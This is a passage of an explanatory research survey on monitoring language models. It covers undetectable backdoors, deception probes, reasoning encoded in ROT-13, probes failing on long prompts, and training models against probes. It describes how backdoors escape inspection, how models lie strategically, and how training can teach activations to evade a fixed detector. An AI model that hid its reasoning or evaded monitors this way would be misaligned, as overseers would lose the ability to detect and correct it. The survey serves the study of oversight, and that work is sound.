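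In general this strategy takes exponential time, but it becomes efficient if the defender has an efficient algorithm for learning every function in the class from examples. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable when ε is small enough. The converse fails in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. In that model, Christiano and colleagues found a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

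### Defences that use the mechanism

A defender can sometimes do better by examining how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of its input and gives the answer stored at the leaf it reaches. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaves as the trigger in both f and f\*. If those leaves are a and b questions deep, these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of the total. This share cannot exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 60 and one of the leaves must be at least 30 questions deep.

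A random input reaches such a deep leaf in f with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a million. The trigger was random, so the deep leaf is almost certainly in f\*. The defender only has to run the given tree once and raise the alarm if the input reaches a leaf that deep.

Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, and they give an example, due to Thomas Read, of how a simple one can fail without any cryptography. The ordinary function returns 1 when the last two of n bits are both 1. The backdoored function also returns 1 when all the bits except the last are 1, which changes the output for only one input, the trigger. Read wrote the backdoored function as a formula in which, on random inputs, each elementary operation receives every possible combination of values at least one time in eight. So no single operation receives an unusual combination on the trigger,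 and a monitor that checked each operation separately would miss the backdoor. A defender might still find it by first rewriting the formula.

### Where efficient defence fails

Christiano and colleagues proved that efficient defence is impossible for general Boolean circuits, assuming that one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Boolean circuits consist of simple logic gates and can express roughly the same functions as neural networks. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

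In the proof, the ordinary function's answers look random to anyone without its key. From the full key, the attacker can make a restricted key that gives the same answers everywhere except at the trigger, where the correct answer still looks random to anyone who holds only the restricted key. The attacker then obfuscates a program that contains the restricted key and the opposite answer for the trigger. With the correct answer instead, the program would behave exactly like the original, and obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Replacing the correct answer with its opposite is also undetectable, because the correct answer looks random. The defender therefore wins at most negligibly more than half the time, even after calculating the value of every gate.

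The proof depends on an ordinary function whose correct answers can't be predicted without the key. The overseers of a language model are often better placed, because they may recognise a harmful action regardless of what happened inside the model. The theorem is more relevant when the output looks acceptable and only the reason for it would cause concern.

Another open question, left by Christiano and colleagues, is whether efficient defence fails for shallow circuits, in which the number of successive steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn this class. The answer could matter for transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers.

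There may also be a limit to how inexplicable a circuit's behaviour can be. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers reversible circuits that act on 3n bits. In a random circuit, about 2^n of the inputs ending in n zeros would give outputs that also end in n zeros. If this never happened in a circuit, it would be a coincidence unless the circuit's structure explained it. The conjecture is that every such circuit has a short explanation that an efficient checker would accept, while 99% of random circuits have none. Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanation could be infeasible.

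### Inspecting a model before it acts

Other theorems concern an inspector who examines a model before any trigger appears. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspector can detect. If secure digital signatures exist, the trainer can do this in any classifier when the inspector sees only its outputs. The trainer can also do it in two simple kinds of network when the inspector has the weights and training data, provided that certain lattice or graph problems are hard. Bogdanov and colleagues studied deep networks with a fixed random first layer and certain limits on the inputs and later layers. They proved that a backdoor in these networks can be almost undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. They also proved that, under standard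 lattice assumptions, no efficient outsider can do what the backdoor lets the trainer do.

A monitor observes the model while the trigger is present, so it has information that these inspectors lack. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a way to neutralise some backdoors during use without detecting them. The method averages the model's answers over slightly altered inputs, and works only if the defender knows roughly how much an input with the trigger differs from an ordinary one. Their impossibility results therefore do not show that a monitor must fail when the model acts.

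### Whether training could find such a code

In all these proofs, somebody designs the function or tampers with its training. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the function in its own proof. One reason to agree, from Bogdanov and colleagues, is that almost all known cryptography uses exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, where small changes can destroy security, and that such operations are hard to express in systems that learn from noisy data. The center finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to understand ordinary networks.

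Kaneko proved a stronger limit for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. A procedure that trains a model to recognise a secret condition from labelled examples is an algorithm for learning that condition. A defender with as many examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and recover the condition about as accurately as the attacker installed it. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a condition that is too hard to learn efficiently.

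Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The secret condition was that a weighted sum of the numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained one copy of each model to give a fixed response when the condition held, and the defender trained another copy to recognise the condition from the same number of labelled examples. The table shows both copies' accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers; chance is 50%.

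| Secret weights | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position counts | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Random weights on all 16 positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With random weights, the attackers' models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, but the experiment shows that the rule was too hard for ordinary training to learn, which is the relevant test for a code that training would have to discover.

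The main weakness of this result as a guide to monitoring is that Kaneko assumes the defender has labelled examples with representative triggers, and does not show how to find them. In one test, where the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the text, he used an existing search method to propose inputs and labelled them by the backdoored model's behaviour. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. This labelling also relied on the backdoored model giving a fixed, easily recognised response. The defender could not label examples this way if a model concealed its reason for an ordinary-looking answer.

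Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover a code that a model develops for its own use. Nobody would choose such a code in advance, and its details could depend on the random starting weights, one of the channels the theorem excludes. The developer would still have some advantages over an outside inspector. The Alignment Research Center points out that a defender with the full key could easily detect the backdoor in the Center's proof, and suggests that records of a model's training might help in a similar way.

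The results on parity suggest that a model is unlikely to learn a complicated code in a single step, but it might still build one gradually. The layers that write the code and the layers that read it train together, so they could start with a simple code and complicate it little by little. A probe trained afterwards would have to learn the finished code all at once. No theorem so far shows that ordinary training would do this, or that it could not.

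## Where ordinary models keep information

No theorem establishes what ordinary training will do, so the next evidence comes from existing models. Training rewards a language model for its outputs, usually without regard to whether outsiders could read its activations. Studies of such models can show how often information ends up in a readable form when training doesn't penalise that form. They can't show that a model needs the form, or that the form would survive training that penalised it.

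### Single directions

Many properties lie along a single direction, which means that the activation contains a fixed vector multiplied by an amount that depends on the property. A linear probe can recover this amount. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe the linear representation hypothesis, which originally held that all of a language model's representations work this way. An activation would then be a sum

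h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is a direction and only a few of the amounts a differ from zero at any moment. The evidence they cite includes studies that found directions for the truth of statements, positions in the board game Othello, and the latitude and longitude of places. As Garg found, though, the text itself largely explains some results of this kind.

A model can have more concept directions than an activation has numbers, because the directions only need to be nearly perpendicular. If two concepts' directions are vectors of length 1 with a dot product of 0.1, one concept present at strength 1 adds only 0.1 to a probe's reading of the other. This slight noise matters little while few concepts are active together.

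### Deception probes

Deception is a hard test of this picture because a lie can look like any other output. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a typical way to build a deception probe. The researchers start with pairs of texts that state facts under instructions to be truthful or deceptive. They record the activations at every token of the fact except the last five and train a logistic regression probe on them at each layer. They keep the layer whose probe best separates honest from deceptive answers in another dataset.

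*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.999 with linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). This shows that the activations contain information about the labels, but not that the model uses it.

Kumar's own experiments suggest that such a probe may respond more to the instruction to lie than to the lie itself. He tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual questions, instructing them to answer either honestly or falsely. Linear probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998. But in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model gave the correct answer despite being told to lie. In the two sizes where Kumar separated these cases from real lies, the probes detected both equally well. He notes that the probes could be detecting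 an intention to deceive, or simply the kind of prompt.

Probes for one kind of lie often failed on another. Kumar trained separate probes on the instructed lies, on lies told while playing a character, and on answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own kind of lie, but between 0.147 and 0.874 on the other kinds. The lowest AUROC came from the largest model, where the probe for instructed lies usually gave honest answers higher scores than answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs.

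The largest model's probe also fell to chance when the model answered in styles such as pirate talk or formal academic prose. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested the new probe on four others, where it had a mean AUROC of 0.983. The information was therefore still readable from the activations when the first probe failed, but that probe had learned a direction that worked only for plain answers.

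Kumar concludes that deception isn't encoded along a single direction, but his test doesn't establish this. He gave a probe only the direction in which the activations varied most, and its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.80, depending on the model. That direction need not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. Ordinary linear probes also use a single direction, because they reduce each activation to one weighted sum, and they reached 0.998. One direction was therefore enough for each kind of lie, although Kumar found none that worked for all of them.

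Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar gap in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Following Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the prefilled answer "No" after each response, then probed the last token. They trained one probe on a general set of lies and another on half of the test conversations, and tested the second on the other half. The table shows the probes' AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through the network.

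| Lie | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be something the model believes it is not, such as human | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do a hazardous task | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The lies about gender came from models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to know the user's gender and had told to keep it secret. Even in these models, a linear probe separated the lies from honest answers perfectly once it was trained on examples. But a perfect score within one dataset may reflect some other difference between its honest and dishonest conversations.

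Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. Without such examples, a high AUROC shows that a probe can separate two sets of conversations, but not that it can recognise strategic deception.

### Concepts that a model could put into words

Better evidence that models use what observers can read comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, needs no labelled examples of the concept it reads. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream would affect the final layer at the same and later token positions. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J. The reading of an activation h is then

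softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token thus has its own direction at each layer. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

Most of the results are for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

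They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The layers where swapping the intermediate concept worked best were earlier than those where swapping the answers directly worked best. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer, and that the "ant" direction did not simply contain some of the answer "6".

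The lens reads only a small part of each activation, but that part had most of the effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each intermediate concept from the average activations on prompts that implied it. They split each vector into a lens part, which combined up to 25 lens directions and typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the lens part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the concept's lens readings at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of trials. The remainder therefore worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept in the form that the lens reads.

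For other tasks, the lens showed information that the model did not use in that form. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name a famous author in that language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the author Claude named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when the task was to continue the text, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish.

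The lens also failed to show information that the model used. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track the number of characters in the current line. The model did this correctly even though no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model had to state how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

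The character count is a natural example of information that affects behaviour but is missed by a generally useful decoder. The count may still be readable by other means, since Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work that found representations of line length. But a builder who relied only on the lens would miss it. The lens also covers only single-token concepts unless it is extended, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network.

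The researchers also tested whether instructions could keep a concept out of the lens's output. They told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared less often than when they told models to think about it, but more often than when the prompt didn't mention it (close to zero). An instruction is a much weaker pressure than training, so this result is weak evidence about whether a model could learn to hide a concept from the lens.

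### Circles and magnitudes

The strongest version of the linear representation hypothesis is false. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points around circles, in calendar order. They found these circles by using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many directions that are each rarely active, and looking for groups of similar directions. By changing the circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

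A circle needs two dimensions, but a linear probe can still read a lot from it. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, with Monday at an angle of 0°. A probe that reads the cosine of the angle gets 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, and less for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. A straight line can also separate the weekend from the rest of the week, but it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because those two groups alternate around the circle. A small nonlinear probe could easily separate them.

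Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, so that late Monday would lie slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. When they moved an early layer's activation around the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in the name of a day, the activations clustered around the seven days, with none in between.

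The time of day had its own direction, almost perpendicular to the circle. Moving an activation part of the way towards the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving it along the time direction changed the prediction by one to two hours. The day and the time are therefore simpler to read than a continuous circle would suggest. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work in which a model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but didn't use the circle for its computation, so the shape alone doesn't show how a model works.

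In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a more radical exception in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything in a single running state. When the researchers trained them to repeat a sequence, the smallest networks distinguished the positions of its tokens by magnitude instead of direction. The larger networks learned linear representations.

A simplified version shows why magnitudes are a problem for linear probes. Suppose a network stores the digits 7 and 3 as the single number 0.73, and a probe must predict whether the second digit is at least 5. If both digits are random, two numbers have different first digits 90% of the time, and the first digits then determine which number is larger. The probe ranks these pairs correctly half the time and the other 10% correctly every time, for an AUROC of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. A decoder that first removes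 the first digit makes no errors. Transformers have less need to pack sequences this tightly, because attention can read from a separate residual stream for every earlier token.

### Reasoning in a simple cipher

Information can stay readable inside a model even when the model writes in a cipher. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its final answers in English. ROT-13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "France" becomes "Senapr". The model correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that required it to identify a person and then a US state, such as a question about the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born.

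To read the reasoning, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to its earlier layers. They measured how much probability this gave to the English translation of each encoded word. The probability was low at layer 40 of 80 and peaked around layer 58. They also compared the model's activations during the encoded reasoning with its activations for concepts in plain English, such as "Sally Ride". The two were more similar when the encoded text mentioned the concept, and this effect was strongest around layer 20. Searching for a known concept therefore worked best at an earlier layer than reading the English directly did.

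Fang and Marks then tried to reconstruct passages of reasoning without using knowledge of the cipher. They took the most likely token at each position from layer 58, dropped repeats, and asked a smaller language model to turn the result into a readable paragraph. Another model graded how closely the paragraph matched the real reasoning. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 barely improved the grades, but keeping only tokens that scored above a threshold improved them a lot. For a question about the president in 1905, the remaining tokens included "Roosevelt", "New York" and "Albany", which were the main steps of the reasoning.

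This is a weak test of whether a model could hide its reasoning, because the training changed what the model wrote and put no pressure on its activations. The easiest solution was probably to work out each English word as before and convert it into code near the end of its computation. Fang and Marks note that their light fine-tuning on translations of the original model's own reasoning may have favoured this solution. They add that a code learned through reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not correspond to English word by word.

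### Longer inputs

Even when information remains readable, an ordinary change of input can make a particular probe fail. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly with short prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid similar requests in prompts filled with computer code, up to nearly a million tokens long. The table shows how often several probes missed attacks and how often they flagged harmless long prompts.

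| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |

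The averaging probe failed because harmless tokens diluted the signal. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one nine-thousandth of the average. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in a prompt this long the harmless tokens can still outweigh the request.

The second row of the table shows that the information was still present. The probe in that row learns its weights in the same way as the averaging probe, but takes the highest value of a running average in which recent tokens count most. It caught over 98% of the long attacks. It also produced many false positives, flagging 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, as well as the long prompts in the table.

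Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but made training 22 times more expensive. Another probe applied attention within windows of ten tokens and used the highest score from any window. It caught 97% of the long attacks without training on any long prompts. Neither method helped as much with conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns, although the training data included some of these. The better probes still missed more than a quarter of such conversations.

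These probes detect what a user is asking for. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether Gemini's behaviour depended on this information, so their results show that it was readable at a given prompt length, but not that the model used it.

### Errors in tool calls

In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) studied tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. They gave 18 models 750 tasks each and trained linear probes to tell correct calls from incorrect ones, using the activations at the last token of the call. In most of the models reliable enough to analyse, the probes' AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. It was about 0.06 higher in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with about 8 billion. Probes trained on some types of error also detected others, often with an AUROC above 0.75. Further training for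 a task may, however, make a model harder to read.

Among the models with about 8 billion parameters, probes did slightly worse on those fine-tuned for tool use, by about 0.05 AUROC on average. The gap was larger between two models built from the same base model. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.95 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant, but only 0.72–0.83 on Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, a model tuned for tool use. To catch 90% of errors, a probe had to wrongly flag 15–35% of correct calls on the Llama model and 50–60% on the Hermes model.

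The tool-tuned model's probe had the harder task, however. The general assistant got 47% of its calls wrong, and almost four-fifths of those errors were arguments of the wrong type, such as text in place of a number. The tool-tuned model got 16% wrong, so its probe had about a third as many errors to learn from, and those errors were more varied. Yeats and colleagues had excluded the general assistant from their main analysis because it made so many errors.

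Even if tuning makes a model's errors harder to read from its activations, the information may be missing rather than hidden. A model that fills in a wrong date by mistake may contain no information that the date is wrong. Tuning might also remove the errors that the model could detect and leave those it couldn't. In either case the missing information would play no part in the model's behaviour, so a probe's failure to find it would not be an example of a model acting on information that a monitor can't read.

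## Experiments that train models against probes

Ordinary training does not penalise a model for having representations that a probe can read. Several groups of researchers have added such a penalty by including a probe's output in the training signal, so that a model scores better when the probe fails to detect some property. Training may then remove the property, shift the activations just far enough that this particular probe misses it, or leave the property encoded in a form that no feasible probe can read. Researchers distinguish these outcomes by checking the model's behaviour and fitting a new probe after training.

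### An early test on tweets

The approach is older than today's language models. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network to turn each tweet into a list of numbers. One classifier used these numbers to predict whether the tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative. A second classifier, called the adversary, was trained to predict the author's race from the same numbers, with dialect as a proxy for race. The network was trained to make those predictions worse.

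After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, where chance was 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and another test on unseen tweets gave 59.7%. A network trained without an adversary gave 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information, although the adversary's score suggested it had removed all of it. An adversary at chance shows only that one classifier is failing with its current weights, which must be continually adjusted because the network changes at every step.

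Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and groups of adversaries all helped in some cases, but none removed the information entirely. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports that a logistic regression fitted after adversarial training still recovered attributes that the training was meant to suppress. It attributes this to adversaries with too little capacity and to correlations between the suppressed attributes and what the model has to predict. By contrast, *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a method that hid demographic attributes better than earlier methods on eight datasets.

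Some of what the later classifiers recovered may have been coincidental patterns in the data. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, repeated the experiments on gender and age. After adversarial training, a new classifier predicted each attribute correctly about 53.5% of the time on held-out tweets from the original collection. On tweets, blogs and reviews from other collections, its accuracy was mostly close to 50%. Even without adversarial training, accuracy for age fell from 67.9% on the original collection to 50–51% on the others. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had learned coincidences specific to one sample. They did not retest race, but their result means that a refitted probe needs testing on data from a new source before anyone concludes that information has survived.

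These experiments also concern information that the network didn't need. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their main datasets so that an author's race, gender or age was no help with the task. The network could have discarded this information without predicting any worse, whereas discarding a fact that a model acts on would change its behaviour.

### Two ways to penalise toxicity

Training can use a probe to change a language model's activations directly, or only to influence which outputs the model learns to prefer. Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared the two in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. Their linear probes used one layer's activations, averaged over the tokens of the response, to predict whether a text classifier would call the response toxic.

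In the direct method, the model learned to imitate 10,000 comments while training reduced

prediction error + λ · p,

where p is the probability of toxicity according to the probe and λ, set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. The probe itself stayed fixed. Since p depends smoothly on the activations, training could calculate how to change the model's weights to lower it.

The indirect method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. The original model wrote five responses to each comment, and the probe picked the least and most toxic. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz ran DPO with the text classifier picking the responses instead.

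The researchers tried three ways to keep detection working: training against ten probes instead of one, keeping two probes out of training, and fitting two new probes after training. The table shows the share of responses that were toxic and the AUROC of each kind of probe. Before training, 22–23% of responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
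|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Under the direct penalty, the probes used in training became slightly worse, but new probes did as well as new probes fitted to the model trained without a penalty. Wehner and Fritz conclude that groups of probes are largely unnecessary when builders can refit a probe after training. They think the penalty mainly lowered the scores of toxic and harmless responses alike, so even changing the old probe's threshold would restore much of its accuracy.

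The DPO results are harder to interpret. New probes did worst on the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on preferences derived from a probe encourages a model to keep the features the probe uses. A more important reason may be that the probe scored the original model's responses before DPO began, so training never rewarded the model for changing its activations while writing the same text. This would explain why probe-based DPO didn't hide toxicity, but not why DPO with the text classifier made toxicity harder for probes to detect. Chance could account for part of the drop in probe performance. The researchers ran each condition once, describe their results as noisy, and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the gap between 38% and 35% is three responses.

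The runs with a direct penalty nevertheless provide a modest test of whether the information remains decodable, because the models kept writing toxic responses and new probes could still detect them. But toxicity is visible in the text, and the probes averaged activations over the tokens that contained it. A model can hardly write an insult without representing its words. The result therefore gives little evidence about properties that leave no trace in the output, such as a hidden reason for an ordinary-looking answer.

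### Fixed and updated probes

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen applied stronger pressure in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), using probes as the only signal for changing the model's behaviour. They compared fixed probes with probes they refitted throughout training.

The harmfulness experiments used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no safety training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse the researchers had removed. The honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers. The simplest detector was a single linear probe. A nonlinear version first passed the activation through a layer of nonlinear units. Either version could also run in a group of 16, which flagged a token if any probe in the group did.

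At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe gave each token of the answers a score z, with positive scores meaning "harmful". The researchers then adjusted the model to reduce

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · D,

where D measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary conversations have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how much this matters. A token with a score of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the total before averaging, while a token with a score of −1 or below adds nothing. For a group of 16, the penalties of all the members add up.

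The researchers trained the updated probes a little further after every change to the model, using the current model's activations on the same 750 harmful and 750 benign texts they had used at the start. In other runs, they replaced the probe after every step with one fitted from scratch.

The table below gives the results for harmfulness. Another language model graded the answers to 40 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, according to how much usable help they gave. The AUROC column shows how well a new linear probe, fitted after training, performed on the best layer. The researchers selected one training step from each run. Among the steps that kept at least 95% of the original model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, they chose the one that gave the least harmful answers on a separate set of prompts.

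| Probes used in training | Mistral, harmfulness | Mistral, fresh probe | Llama, harmfulness | Llama, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| One linear, fixed | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| One linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| One linear, new at each step | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 16 nonlinear, fixed | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 16 nonlinear, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
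| 16 nonlinear, new at each step | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

Training against fixed probes reduced the penalty to zero, but the models still gave harmful help. Training against updated probes did change their behaviour. In every case, a newly trained linear probe could distinguish harmful from benign text almost as well as before, even when the training had used nonlinear probes. Some later layers became harder to read, but only in the runs that used a new probe at each step.

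The less harmful models seldom behaved as a developer would want, and they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or fragments. The penalty specifies which activations to avoid but not what a good answer is.

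Performance on ordinary tasks did not fall much, partly because the researchers excluded steps where it had dropped by more than 5%. With the updated linear probe, Mistral's scores fell from 0.45 to 0.39 for instruction following and from 0.56 to 0.53 for knowledge, but rose from 0.39 to 0.43 for mathematics.

The researchers measured honesty with MASK, a test in which a model is asked what it believes and then pressured to say something else. Before training, Qwen3-14B's answers under pressure matched its stated beliefs 47% of the time. Training raised this to 63% with one updated linear probe, 70% with 16 nonlinear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones, with no loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The answers also stayed coherent. When asked to write an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and leaked documents, while a trained model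 objected that the animal was real.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the training step, out of up to 30, at which the model was most honest on the same 100 prompts they used to report the results. The results for different detectors differ by only a few prompts, which may be due to chance.

A fresh linear probe distinguished honest from dishonest texts with an AUROC of 0.99 before training and 0.98–0.99 afterwards when the models had been instructed to lie, as they had been in the training data. On MASK, where the researchers measured the improvement in behaviour, the AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.69–0.72 afterwards. Training lowered the AUROC only slightly there, but a monitor of this kind would have been unreliable on those lies even before training.

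### Drift, evasion and concealment

When a fixed probe stops working, the information it used to detect may have moved without becoming harder to decode. Some of this movement is drift, a side effect of training that *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) observed even without a penalty. A penalty can also push activations away from a probe, which is evasion. Concealment is more serious than either because the model still uses the information, but a well-trained new probe cannot decode it.

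The fixed probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* failed because training shifted the activations for harmful and benign answers together, in the direction that lowered the probe's score, until the harmful ones crossed the threshold. Suppose harmful answers originally score about 2 and benign ones about −2, with the threshold at 0. If training lowers every score by 4, harmful answers score −2 and benign ones −6. The probe now flags nothing, so its recall drops from 100% to zero. Its AUROC is unchanged because every harmful answer still scores higher than every benign one, and moving the threshold to −4 would make the probe work again.

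The updated probes could not fail in this way, because each update could move the threshold along with the activations. The angle between the original linear probe's weights and those of later probes also grew to as much as about 90°, at which the two directions do not overlap. This suggests the model had thoroughly reorganised how it represents harmfulness.

However, angles between probes are a poor measure of such changes. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different sets of 500 examples from one unchanged model and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights, which corresponds to an angle of about 76°. Activations have so many dimensions that many nearly perpendicular directions can separate the same two classes. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers refitted their probes on the same texts every time, so differences between samples cannot explain the rotation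 they saw. But the rotation doesn't show how much the model's own use of the information changed. The AUROC of a fresh probe, which barely changed, is better evidence that the information remained readable.

Refitting a probe on suitable labelled examples can therefore correct for simple evasion as well as drift. No run so far has produced a model that kept misbehaving while newly trained probes failed to detect the misbehaviour.

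### Learning which lies a detector misses

A probe can shape a model's behaviour without reading that model's activations. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a case where developers use a probe to help people label training data. The labellers prefer lies to truthful answers, but when the probe flags an answer, a more careful reviewer checks it.

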